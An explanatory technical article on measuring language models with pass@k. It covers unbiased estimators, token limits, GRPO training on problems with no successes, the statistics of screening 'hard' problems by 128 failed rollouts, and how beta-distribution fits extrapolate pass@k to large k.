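# Measuring whether a model can solve hard problems: pass@k, few successes and token limits

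## What pass@k measures and how a token limit enters it

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts sampled from a language model solves a given problem. Researchers first used it to score programs written by models, and it is now the usual measure in work on training models to reason. Every reported value depends on how many attempts researchers sample and how many tokens they allow each attempt before cutting it off. Either choice can make a model look unable to solve a problem that it solves fairly often under other conditions.

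A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the choice of each token is partly random. Two attempts at the same problem can therefore differ, and one may reach the right answer while the other makes a mistake partway through. A rollout is one complete attempt, including the reasoning. The pass rate, p, is the probability that a single rollout is correct for a fixed model, problem and set of sampling settings. Researchers can't observe p directly, so they sample n rollouts and estimate p from the number of correct ones, c.

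Counting successes across thousands of rollouts requires an automatic check. In mathematics, a program compares the final answer with a reference answer. For code, Chen, Tworek and colleagues ran each program against unit tests in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). They wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each, and counted a program as correct if it passed all of its tests. OpenAI's Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. Its pass rate varied widely between problems. Chen and colleagues give three examples, with pass rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. These checks cover only the end result, so a lucky guess counts as a success.

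### Why training needs at least one success

The same check can supply the reward in training. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open recipe for refining language models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for this. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and the rollout earns a fixed reward if the answer is correct and zero otherwise. Training then makes higher-scoring rollouts more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. In the basic form, training uses no worked solutions, so the model learns about a problem only from its own attempts.

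"Better" needs a standard of comparison. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, the standard is the other rollouts for the same problem. The training program samples a group of G rollouts, gives each a reward r of 1 or 0, and computes an "advantage" for each:

advantage of rollout i = r_i − (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_G) / G

If one rollout in a group of eight is correct, the mean reward is 0.125. The correct rollout has an advantage of +0.875 and each of the others −0.125, so the update shifts the model towards the attempt that worked. If all eight fail, every reward and the mean are 0, so every advantage is 0 − 0 = 0. Because the update weights each rollout by its advantage, the problem then contributes nothing to it. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) point out in *POPE*, a paper on training with hard problems, that neither larger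 batches of problems nor longer training supplies the missing signal while success stays this rare. The model may still change through what it learns on other problems.

Many implementations also divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If every rollout fails, the advantages are still zero, because the denominator includes a small positive constant to prevent division by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) explains. The division magnifies rare successes. In the group of eight, the advantage of the only correct rollout rises from 0.875 to about 2.65. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this among the method's biases, since questions with nearly all answers right or nearly all wrong get larger advantages than questions in between.

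Hard problems rarely yield a usable group. At a pass rate of 1%, a group of eight contains a success about 8% of the time and a group of sixteen about 15% of the time. Some training systems drop the groups with no successes. *DAPO* (2025) samples more problems than it needs and filters out those on which the group's accuracy is exactly 0 or 1, because all the advantages are zero in both cases. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that with a fixed group size this rule discards difficult problems almost by design and concentrates training on problems of medium difficulty.

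Average accuracy can rise without the model solving any new problems. If a model has a pass rate of 0.6 on half of the problems in a training set and zero on the other half, training that lifts the easier half to 0.9 raises average accuracy from 0.30 to 0.45, but the other half remains unsolved. The unsolved part of a real training set can be large. Qu and colleagues sampled 32 rollouts of up to 16,000 tokens from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, for each problem in DAPO-MATH-17K, a collection of mathematics problems. The model produced a correct rollout for fewer than half of the problems. Researchers therefore track solvability, meaning whether any rollout succeeds, separately from average accuracy.

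### From the pass rate to pass@k

If k rollouts are independent and each fails with probability 1 − p, then all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Pass@k is the probability of the opposite event:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@1 is the pass rate. For the HumanEval problem with p = 0.17, eight attempts give a pass@8 of 0.77. For the problem with p = 0.005, eight attempts give 0.04 and a hundred give 0.39. When k equals the size of a GRPO group, pass@k is also the probability that the group contains a success, which is partly why Qu and colleagues use it to measure solvability.

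When k × p is small, pass@k is close to k × p, so doubling the attempts roughly doubles the chance of a success. As k grows, pass@k approaches 1 for any problem with a pass rate above zero. The formula therefore gives no natural cutoff between problems a model can solve and problems it cannot. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) avoids the common term "coverage" for this reason. The term suggests that each problem either is or is not solved after k attempts, but the model has a probability of solving each one.

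### Estimating pass@k from a finite sample

The oldest way to estimate pass@k is to sample exactly k rollouts and record whether any is correct. Chen and colleagues found this too noisy, and sampled more rollouts than k (200 per problem, for values of k up to 100). Their estimator follows from counting. Write C(n, k) for the number of different sets of k rollouts that one can choose from n. If c of the n rollouts are correct, then n − c are not, and C(n − c, k) of the sets contain no correct rollout. The share of sets with at least one success is

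estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

When fewer than k rollouts failed, every set of k includes a success and the estimate is 1. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) gives a short proof that the estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true value. Since the rollouts are independent, any k of them form a fair trial of k attempts. Scoring such a set 1 if it contains a success and 0 otherwise gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of pass@k, and averaging over all the sets reduces the noise without adding bias. The same n rollouts can be used to estimate pass@k for every k up to n.

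With n = 16 rollouts, c = 1 success and k = 8, there are C(16, 8) = 12,870 sets of eight, of which C(15, 8) = 6,435 miss the success. The estimate of pass@8 is therefore 1 − 6,435/12,870 = 0.50. A shortcut that puts the observed success rate c/n into the formula for pass@k gives 1 − (15/16)^8 = 0.40. Chen and colleagues call this shortcut biased and attribute the gap to drawing the k rollouts from the pool with replacement. The same failed rollout can then appear twice in a set of eight, which makes the success easier to miss.

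But if the true pass rate is exactly 1/16, 0.40 is correct and 0.50 is too high. We have to judge the two estimates over all the samples that could have occurred. The table compares them this way for a problem with p = 1/16, where the true pass@8 is 0.403.

| Successes in 16 rollouts | How often this happens | Unbiased estimate of pass@8 | Shortcut estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.6% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
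| 1 | 38.0% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 19.0% | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 5.9% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 4 or more | 1.5% | 0.96 or more | 0.90 or more |
| Average | | 0.40 | 0.34 |

More than a third of the time, the sample contains no success and both estimates are zero. The unbiased estimator makes up for these cases by running high in the others. The shortcut does not make up for them, and it averages 0.34. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) attributes this shortfall to the shape of 1 − (1 − p)^k, which flattens as p increases, so errors in p that average to zero still lower the average estimate of pass@k.

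The table also shows that an unbiased estimate can be far from the true value for a single problem. With sixteen rollouts, the pass@8 estimate is 0 for no successes, 0.50 for one and 0.77 for two, so it is rarely near 0.40. A single success always gives an estimate of k/n, whatever the true pass rate, because a random set of k out of n rollouts includes any particular one with probability k/n. One success in sixteen therefore gives a pass@4 of 0.25, a pass@8 of 0.50 and a pass@16 of 1. A problem with a pass rate of 0.01 produces exactly one success in sixteen about 14% of the time, and a problem with a pass rate of 0.20 does so about 11% of the time. In both cases the pass@8 estimate is 0.50, although the true values are 0.08 and 0.83.

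When n = k, there is only one set of k samples to choose, so the estimate for a problem can only be 0 or 1. The average over several hundred problems may still be accurate enough, but the estimate for any one problem is based on only one draw of k samples.

Below k no unbiased estimate exists at all. Walder and Karkhanis derive this from a theorem of Kolmogorov's, and the argument is short. Suppose that someone has n rollouts and any rule whatever for turning the number of successes into an estimate, with g(c) the estimate after c successes. The average of the estimates is the sum, over every c from 0 to n, of

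g(c) × C(n, c) × p^c × (1 − p)^(n − c)

This average is a polynomial in p of degree at most n. The target, 1 − (1 − p)^k, is a polynomial of degree k. For the rule to be unbiased, the two must agree at every p between 0 and 1, and polynomials that agree on a whole interval have the same coefficients. So no rule can be unbiased if k exceeds n. For example, with one rollout and k = 2, the target is the curve 2p − p², but the average of any estimate is a straight line in p.

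Researchers who want to estimate pass@60 from five rollouts must therefore add an assumption. Tironi and colleagues assume that pass rates across a benchmark follow a smooth family of distributions, fit that family to the counts, and use the fit to estimate pass@k for any k. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, their 95% intervals for pass@60 from five rollouts per problem averaged 25 percentage points wide. The intervals covered the values computed from 80 rollouts for all 20 models, but they describe the benchmark as a whole and add little information about individual problems. Tironi and colleagues recommend the counting estimator whenever there are at least k rollouts per problem.

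### What the token limit does to the pass rate

So far p has stood for a single number. In practice every rollout has a token limit L, at which software cuts it off, so an attempt can end with a right answer, a wrong answer or no answer. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) illustrates all three with the problem of finding the least odd prime factor of 2019^8 + 1, which is 97. One rollout from the open model Qwen3-8B reached 97 after 1,478 tokens. Another made an arithmetic slip, rejected 97 and returned 353 after 3,032 tokens. A third was testing small primes one by one and had got as far as 43 when it hit the limit of 4,096 tokens, so we don't know what it would have answered. At a limit of 1,000 tokens all three would have counted as failures, and the problem would have looked unsolved.

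If only finished rollouts can count as correct, the pass rate at limit L splits into two factors:

p_L = Pr(finishes within L) × Pr(correct, given that it finishes within L)

and pass@k at that limit is 1 − (1 − p_L)^k. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses the same factorisation and estimates each factor from counts. The share of rollouts that finish estimates the chance of finishing, and the number of successes divided by the number of finished rollouts estimates the accuracy. Their product is c/n, so a report that gives only c/n has thrown the distinction away.

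Suppose that 5% of a model's rollouts finish within 4,000 tokens and that a fifth of those are correct. Then p_L is 0.01 and pass@8 is 0.08. If the same model finishes half of its rollouts within 16,000 tokens, and a fifth of those are correct, p_L is 0.10 and pass@8 is 0.57. Here, making about ten times as many attempts could compensate for the tighter limit. But if every correct solution took more than 4,000 tokens, more attempts would not help, because p_L would be zero at that limit and so would pass@k for every k.

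Raising the limit cannot lower p_L, provided that the limit only cuts off the text and does not change what the model writes before the cut. Accuracy among finished rollouts can fall, because, as Jiang and colleagues note, the set of finished rollouts changes with the limit. A tight limit admits only the quick attempts, and a looser one adds slower attempts that may be better or worse. High accuracy among the rollouts that finish within a 4,000-token limit is therefore weak evidence about the rollouts that do not.

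Jiang and colleagues measured the effect on 1,387 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, using ten rollouts per problem from each of ten models or model versions. They applied the smaller limits to rollouts recorded under the largest one, so the differences between the rows below do not come from sampling.

| Token limit | Mean pass@5 | Mean pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
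| 256 | 0.091 | 0.105 |
| 512 | 0.483 | 0.514 |
| 1,024 | 0.812 | 0.838 |
| 2,048 | 0.920 | 0.938 |
| 4,096 | 0.944 | 0.958 |

At a limit of 512 tokens, doubling the number of attempts, k, from five to ten adds 3 percentage points, while doubling the limit adds 33. At 2,048 tokens, either change adds about 2. Over this range, raising the limit therefore helps far more than raising k, but only while the limit is restricting the model. These token counts do not carry over to harder problems, because MATH is easy for current models and the limits are short by current standards.

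The share of answers that a token limit truncates also depends on the problems and the model. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports truncation rates for eight models at a limit of 32,768 tokens. On MATH-500, a subset of MATH, the rates ran from 0.1% to 0.9%. On the harder AIME problems they ran from 0.3% to 11.4%, and the four reasoning models, which write the longest answers, were all between 6.8% and 11.4%. In Jiang and colleagues' data, the weaker Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models mostly failed by finishing with a wrong answer, while several stronger models that write longer answers failed more often by running out of tokens. Raising the limit can therefore help those stronger models more.

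Scoring conventions for truncated rollouts vary too. The usual one gives no credit unless the text already contains an answer. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports that on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, 99.0% of the rollouts that finished within 512 tokens were correct. So were 31.8% of the truncated ones, because extraction rules and additional processing recovered an answer from the partial text. At 128 tokens, the truncated text contained almost no recoverable answers. Under this convention, p_L gains another term, the truncation rate times the accuracy of truncated rollouts. *LLM Complexity* (2026) cuts each reasoning trace at a series of limits from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens and prompts the model at each cut to answer from what it has written so far. This measures what the model can conclude from partial reasoning, so the results are not comparable with scores that count every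 unfinished rollout as a failure.

In RLVR, this convention also affects training. A rollout that reaches the token limit without an answer earns zero reward, the same as a wrong answer. If all eight rollouts for a problem are unfinished, all eight advantages are zero, and the rewards alone do not distinguish a problem the model cannot solve from one it had too few tokens to finish. A pass@k value therefore depends on the model, the problem, the token limit and the sampling settings.

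### Averages over many problems

Researchers usually estimate pass@k for each problem in a set and publish the mean. Many papers report a similar measure, the share of problems with at least one correct rollout among the n sampled. The two can differ widely. Suppose model A gets exactly one of 16 rollouts right on each of 100 problems, and model B gets all 16 right on 50 problems and none right on the other 50. Average estimated pass@8 is 0.50 for both. The share of problems with at least one correct rollout is 100% for A and 50% for B, while average accuracy is 6% for A and 50% for B.

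The share of problems with at least one observed success estimates average pass@k at k = n. It tends to rise with every additional rollout, so comparing a model that had 16 rollouts per problem with one that had 64 favours the second. It is also an error to average the pass rates before applying the formula. Model B's average pass rate is 0.5, which would give a pass@8 of 0.996 instead of 0.50.

Averaging over problems also explains why the best temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of tokens, can depend on k. For one of their smaller models, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 was best for pass@100. This could not happen on a single problem, because pass@k rises with the pass rate p at every k, so the temperature with the highest pass rate is always best. It can happen across many problems if a higher temperature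 lowers pass rates that were already fairly high and raises others from almost nothing to one or two per cent. Average pass@1 then falls while average pass@100 rises. By the same arithmetic, a base model's average pass@k can overtake that of its RLVR-trained version at large k, though researchers dispute what this pattern means.

Walder and Karkhanis also track the cumulative solve rate, which is the share of training problems that the model has solved at least once during training. It pools attempts by many successive versions of the model, and it cannot fall even if the model later loses the ability to solve a problem. In one of their runs, which trained Google's Gemma 2 9B on visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, the cumulative solve rate reached 84% on the training puzzles, while the trained model's pass@16 on held-out puzzles was 44.5%. The different puzzles account for some of that gap. The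 rest may come as much from the number of attempts pooled in the 84% as from what the final model can do.

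## Choosing hard problems by 128 failed attempts

Qu and colleagues wanted to study how a model learns from problems it cannot yet solve. They took candidates from three sources of mathematics problems: DAPO, OmniMath (difficulty levels 5 to 8) and AceReason. For each candidate, they sampled 128 rollouts of up to about 32,000 tokens from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and they added the problem to the hard set only if all 128 failed. This is a much stricter test than the eight or sixteen rollouts of a typical training group. Yet the same model solved some of the problems when it attempted the hard set again, before any training.

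### The definition and the screen

Qu and colleagues call a problem hard for a base model if its estimated pass@k is about zero "for a sufficiently large value of k", and easy otherwise. The definition doesn't specify k, but without a limit on k, almost no problem would count as hard, because few pass rates are exactly zero. Unless the sampling software discards unlikely tokens, every token has some chance of appearing, so a model can at least guess a short answer.

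A problem counts as "hard" if none of 128 rollouts is correct at a limit of 32,000 tokens. Even one correct rollout makes it "easy". The easy problems in the paper's controlled comparisons are far above that threshold, with the base model solving one group about 30% of the time and another about 60%.

The long token limit keeps truncation from making easy problems look hard. Qu and colleagues found that problems that look hard only because of truncation often cause little difficulty in training, because the model learns to shorten its reasoning. They wanted problems that the model fails to solve even when it has enough tokens to write a solution.

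### What 128 failures rule out

A problem with pass rate p produces 128 failures in a row with probability (1 − p)^128. To find the largest pass rate that is still reasonably compatible with that result, we set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/128) ≈ 0.023

So the 95% upper bound on the pass rate is 2.3%. For n failed rollouts, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Here, 3/128 also gives 2.3%. Similarly, if the pass rate is p, it takes about 3/p rollouts to have a 95% chance of at least one success.

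| True pass rate | Chance of 128 failures | Pass@16 | Rollouts for a 95% chance of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 56% | 59 |
| 2.3% | 5% | 31% | 129 |
| 1% | 28% | 15% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 53% | 7.7% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 88% | 1.6% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 0.2% | 29,956 |

The screen reliably removes problems with a pass rate of 5%. It removes most problems with a pass rate of 1% but lets more than a quarter of them through, and it hardly separates a pass rate of 0.1% from one of 0.01%. A stricter screen soon takes a lot of compute. In a set of 256 problems, giving every problem with a pass rate of 0.1% a 95% chance of at least one success would take about 767,000 rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens each.

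The probability that a given problem in the hard set has a pass rate below 2.3% depends on the pass rates in the candidate pool, so the bound doesn't mean it is 95%. If a pool contains 1,000 problems with a pass rate of 2.3%, the model will fail all 128 attempts on about 50 of them by bad luck, and those problems will enter the set.

An ordinary error bar doesn't show this uncertainty. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, note that with no successes the standard estimate of pass@k is zero for every k. The usual standard error is then zero too, because it is calculated by putting the observed success rate into the variance formula. The score would be reported as 0 ± 0 even for a problem that the model might solve once in a hundred attempts.

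### Measuring the selected problems again

In the paper's results table, the base model has a pass@1 of 0.57% and a pass@16 of 7.42% on the hard set. These numbers must come from fresh rollouts, since none of the screening rollouts succeeded.

Before attributing the difference to selection, we should check that the two measurements match. Both used the same model and a token limit of about 32,000. The re-tested problems come from the set that passed the screen (the training mixtures use 256 of them), and the re-test used 64 rollouts per problem. Qu and colleagues report a temperature of 0.8 for training but give no value for the screen or the re-test. If the screen and the re-test used different temperatures, some of the change could come from that.

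Selection alone can produce an average of this size. A problem with a pass rate of 0.57% fails 128 times in a row 48% of the time, so such problems will be common among those selected. The expected pass rate after 128 failures depends on the prior, which is an assumption about how likely each pass rate was before sampling. If every pass rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely, the expected pass rate is 1/130, or 0.77%, and the expected pass@16 is 11.0%. The Jeffreys prior, a standard alternative with more weight near 0 and 1, gives 0.39% and 5.7%. Both measured values fall between the two predictions. Neither prior realistically describes mathematics problems, but they show that a re-test should find successes at about this rate.

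The pass@16 figure gives some information about how pass rates differ within the set. If every problem had a pass rate of 0.57%, pass@16 would be 1 − 0.9943^16, or 8.7%. The measured value is lower because successes cluster on some problems, and a second success in the same 16 attempts doesn't raise pass@16. For example, a set in which a fifth of the problems have a pass rate of 2.8% and the rest have zero would match both the 0.57% average and the measured pass@16. A problem with a pass rate of 2.8% has a 2.6% chance of failing all 128 attempts and getting through the screen, so this mixture would require about 2,000 candidate problems with that pass rate. The sources are large enough for that to be possible (DAPO-MATH-17K alone has about 17,000 problems), but a difference in sampling settings could also have contributed.

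Any claim that a model solves new problems after training should therefore start from a re-measured baseline. Suppose the unchanged model is sampled again, with 64 fresh rollouts for each of the 256 problems. With equal pass rates of 0.57%, about 78 problems would show at least one success. In the unequal example, about 44 would. Someone who assumed a baseline of zero would count all of these as newly solved, although the model had learned nothing. Qu and colleagues avoid this error by listing the base model beside the trained ones. Its pass@16 is 7.4%, compared with 32.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning on the hard set.

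This effect is regression to the mean. Problems chosen for their unusually bad results tend to have both low pass rates and bad luck, and only the low pass rates persist in the next sample. The fix is to choose the problems with one batch of rollouts and measure the baseline with another. The baseline measurement needs the same token limit, temperature, answer check and number of attempts as the trained model's.

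A re-measured baseline has its own uncertainty, which depends on the claim. Milletarì and Kundu separate two parts. For M problems with N rollouts each,

variance of the average pass rate = (τ² + w/N) / M

where τ² is the variance of the true pass rates between problems and w is the average of p(1 − p). More rollouts per problem shrink only the second term. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, they found a standard error of 0.073 when they kept the two levels apart. Treating all 400 attempts as separate tasks gave 0.025, which is about three times too small.

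For a claim about these 256 problems, only the w/N term matters. With 64 rollouts per problem, it gives a standard error of at most 0.06 percentage points, so 0.57% is clearly above zero. For a claim about hard problems in general, the standard error also has to account for τ², and we have to assume that the 256 are a fair sample of hard problems.

### Borrowing information from other problems

Re-testing measures the set as a whole fairly well, but most individual problems still have no successes. Several groups have tried to improve estimates from such sparse counts by using results from other problems. The simplest step is to put a prior on each pass rate, as in the calculation above. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), which argues against the usual error bars for small evaluations, recommends this for pass@k on a single question. A score for a whole benchmark also needs a hierarchical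 model, in which the questions' pass rates come from a shared distribution.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, estimate that shared distribution from the data. They assume that pass rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. The number of successes on each problem then follows a binomial distribution for that problem's pass rate. They choose the α and β that make the observed counts most probable, and read off the average pass@k for any k:

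pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function. The same fit gives an estimate for a single problem. After c successes in n rollouts, the expected pass rate is (α + c) / (α + β + n).

For a problem with no successes, this formula's estimate depends largely on the curve assumed in the fit. With α = 0.5 and β = 2, a problem with no successes in 128 rollouts has an expected pass rate of 0.38%. If α is 0.1 instead, the expected pass rate falls to 0.08%. For a problem with 64 successes, the same change only moves the estimate from 49.4% to 49.3%, because the rollouts largely determine it.

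Researchers cannot apply the method to a set like POPE's alone, because when every count is zero, the best-fitting distribution puts all its weight at a pass rate of zero and predicts that pass@k is zero for every k. They would have to fit the distribution to the full pool of candidates, including the problems the screen rejected, and then use it to interpret the zeros.

Kazdan and colleagues also change how rollouts are divided among problems. Their procedure always samples next from the problem with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the one with the fewest attempts. Problems without a success therefore receive most of the budget. They reason that at large k the easy problems are already solved, so there is little use in distinguishing a pass rate of 0.25 from one of 0.75.

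Kazdan and colleagues tested predictions for k up to 1,000 on mathematics problems, programming problems and harmful prompts, with 10,000 recorded attempts per problem as the reference. Their method came closest to the reference across models and datasets. The common alternative, fitting a straight line to pass@k on logarithmic axes, often predicted success rates above 100%. One reason is that the fitted points are not independent, because they all come from the same rollouts. Another is that the straight-line pattern may appear only at values of k beyond the data. The sampling rule helped a great deal on synthetic data with one very hard problem among many easy ones, but Kazdan and colleagues could not isolate its benefit on the real data.

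Tironi and colleagues extended the approach in November 2026 to mixtures of up to four beta distributions, with a statistical criterion that penalises extra components. The criterion selected a single beta distribution in 95% of the fits, which makes the method the same as the earlier one in those cases. To test the method, they took 80 recorded rollouts per problem, hid most of them, and used the rest to predict the pass@60 computed from all 80. The table compares the method's average error with that of the shortcut of putting the observed success rate straight into the pass@k formula. The competition results cover 20 open models on four sets of 30 problems. The science results cover four model configurations on 3,600 questions from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test.

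| Rollouts per problem | Competition, shortcut | Competition, beta fit | Science, shortcut | Science, beta fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.3 | 4.6 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 3.8 | 11.7 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 6.6 | 0.6 |
| 40 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| 60 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 0.2 |

*Average error in pass@60, in percentage points.*

With five rollouts, the fit removes more than half of the error on the competition sets and about nine tenths on the science questions, where there are far more problems to learn the distribution from. Its advantage shrinks with more rollouts. At 60, the counting estimator can measure pass@60 directly, and its errors of 1.2 and 0.1 points are smaller than those of both methods. The reference includes the hidden rollouts, so all the errors shrink somewhat automatically as the sample grows.

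These are good results for estimating a benchmark average at twelve times the observed number of rollouts. They are weaker evidence about a set of problems selected for having no successes. An error of two points is small for a competition benchmark, but it would be more than a quarter of the base model's 7.4% on the hard set.

### Why the lowest pass rates decide the forecast

Extrapolating to large k depends mainly on the share of problems with very small pass rates. After k attempts, a problem with a pass rate well above 1/k has almost certainly been solved, so the problems still unsolved mostly have pass rates around 1/k or below. The average failure rate at k = 10,000 therefore depends on how many problems have pass rates near or below 0.01%, and whether an easier problem has a pass rate of 20% or 60% makes practically no difference.

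Schaeffer and colleagues turned this into a theorem. Suppose that near zero the density of pass rates behaves like C × p^(b − 1), for positive constants C and b. Then for large k,

1 − pass@k ≈ C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. They also proved the converse under mild conditions: a power law of this form in k requires a tail of this form. On each single problem the failure rate falls exponentially. The slower decline of the average comes from the supply of ever harder problems. For a beta distribution, b is equal to α. With α = 1, a hundredfold increase in k cuts the failure rate by a factor of 100, and with α = 0.5 it cuts it only by a factor of 10.

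Unfortunately, the data constrain this part of the distribution least. Schaeffer and colleagues observe that pass rates between 0 and 1/n, where n is the number of samples, are too small to resolve. Researchers know how many problems fall in that range, but not where in the range they fall. A problem with a pass rate of 0.1% has an 88% chance of showing no success in 128 rollouts, and a problem with a pass rate of 0.001% has a 99.9% chance, so the screen barely separates them. Over 1,000 rollouts, the model would have a 63% chance of solving the first problem at least once and a 1% chance of solving the second.

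Their own estimator fits a distribution whose total weight in the unresolved range matches the share of problems observed there. On synthetic data, its relative error in the exponent b was about a tenth that of a straight-line fit. But how that weight is spread within the range still depends on the assumed curve. Kazdan and colleagues later found that the method's coarse bins put too much weight on low pass rates, and that when they extended the method to forecast pass@k, its forecasts were consistently too low at large k.

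Adding more problems does not remove the difficulty. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) shows that n rollouts per problem determine only the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n across problems, where p is a problem's pass rate. Pass@k for k above n also depends on higher powers, so two collections of problems can produce exactly the same distribution of success counts and still differ in pass@k. The paper constructs two such collections that 64 rollouts per problem cannot distinguish, however many problems are used. In one, the pass rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the failure rate, 1 − pass@k, is 1/(k + 1). The other has a limited number of distinct pass rates, all above zero, and its failure rate eventually falls exponentially with k.

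Singh and Singh tested how much this matters in practice, using public data with 10,000 rollouts per problem from two of Meta's Llama 3 models. They asked which failure rates at k = 1,000 would be compatible with the counts from only 16 or 64 rollouts per problem, even with unlimited problems.

| Problems and model | Failure rate at k = 1,000 | Compatible with 16 rollouts | Compatible with 64 rollouts |
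|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 8B model | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| MATH, 70B model | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| GSM8K, 70B model | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests (programming), 70B model | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

Going from 16 to 64 rollouts per problem makes the ranges much narrower here. But the narrow ranges hold only if the distribution of counts is known exactly, and a benchmark of about 130 problems is too small for that. For an evaluation of that size with 16 rollouts, Singh and Singh give a deliberately cautious 95% interval that assumes nothing about the distribution's shape. For the 8B model on MATH, it typically runs from almost zero to 42%.

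Even with 10,000 attempts per problem, the estimated failure rate depends somewhat on assumptions. On CodeContests, 87 of the 140 problems had no successes. The failure rate at k = 1,000 is 71.3% if we assume their pass rates are exactly zero, and 67.8% if we add half a success to each count, as the Jeffreys prior implies.

On the same data, the beta fit overestimated failure rates on MATH and underestimated them on GSM8K. Fitted to counts from 64 rollouts per problem, it predicted failure rates at k = 1,000 of 8.7% and 4.3% for the two models on MATH, compared with reference values (with the half-success adjustment) of 6.6% and 3.0%. On GSM8K it predicted 0.001%, compared with a reference of 0.21%. The absolute error is tiny, but it concerns the only hard problem in the set. Of the 127 problems, 126 had pass rates above 20%, and the remaining one had 13 successes in 10,000 rollouts. A smooth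 curve fitted to the other 126 gives such a problem almost no probability. A screen of 128 rollouts would label it hard about 85% of the time, although the same model would have a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts.

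## Counting solvable problems during training with eight attempts of 16,000 tokens

Qu and colleagues compared several ways of training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 problems that had passed their screen. To follow each run, they plotted the share of problems that the model solved at least once in eight attempts of about 16,000 tokens (pass@8). This is a much weaker test than the screen, which gave the model 128 attempts of 32,000 tokens. Pass@8 may rise because the model finds solutions it could not find before, because it more often finds solutions it used to find once in a hundred attempts, or because attempts that used to run out of tokens now finish. Later tests at 32,000 tokens only partly separate these explanations.

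### Training on the hard problems alone

All the runs used GRPO with eight rollouts per problem and a limit of 16,384 tokens per rollout. In the simplest run, the model trained only on the hard problems. At first, most groups of eight rollouts contained no success. After enough steps, the model earned some reward on about 6% of the problems.

Qu and colleagues then tried to make the model explore more by adding a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. A model with higher entropy writes more varied attempts and might find a correct one. Pass@8 stayed close to that of the simple run, while entropy grew out of control early in training and did not return to normal.

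Raising the clip ratio also increased entropy without clearly improving pass@8. This ratio limits how far one GRPO update can raise a token's probability, so a higher ratio lets training reinforce a rare correct attempt more strongly. Qu and colleagues explain that the tokens in a rare success start with very low probability, and one small update cannot train the model to reproduce the whole attempt. The update mostly makes the model's usual tokens less likely, which makes later attempts more random.

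They also trained the model to maximise pass@k directly, and this did worse than the simple run. They used a formula from Walder and Karkhanis that gives failed attempts some credit when other attempts in the group succeed. For a group of n attempts,

weight of a correct attempt = k/n

weight of a failed attempt = (k/n) × (pass@(k − 1) estimated from the other n − 1 attempts)

With eight attempts, one success and k = 4, the correct attempt gets a weight of 0.50 and each failed attempt gets 0.21. With k = 8, all eight get a weight of 1, so every weight becomes zero when training subtracts the group mean. If all eight fail, every weight is zero for any k. Qu and colleagues found that pass@8 and average reward both fell as they increased k. They attribute this to the credit given to failed attempts.

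Walder and Karkhanis had reported the opposite on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Ordinary training of Gemma 2 9B stalled, with a pass@16 of 8% on held-out puzzles, while training for pass@8 reached 44.5%. They sampled 16 attempts per puzzle, and their model must have had some successes to learn from. They also used a different version of the weights. For each attempt in a set of k, it takes the best reward in the set and subtracts the best reward among the other k − 1 attempts, so failed attempts get a weight of zero. The disagreement may therefore come from the choice of weights as much as from the problems, and the negative result doesn't show that every form of pass@k training fails on hard problems.

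Adding easier problems did not help either. Qu and colleagues mixed in 256 problems that the base model solved about 30% of the time or, in another run, about 60%. With the 30% problems, solvability on the hard set rose faster at first but levelled off lower than in the run without easier problems. With the 60% problems, the model solved even fewer hard problems. They call this ray interference: all problems share the same weights, and training favours those on which the model already earns reward.

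A pair of problems, one hard and one easy, illustrates the effect. When the model trained on the hard problem alone, it often earned no reward until it succeeded by chance, and then it improved quickly. Adding an unrelated easy problem slowed this down considerably. The example also shows how ordinary training can make progress on a problem that passed the screen, because after one lucky success, training can make success common.

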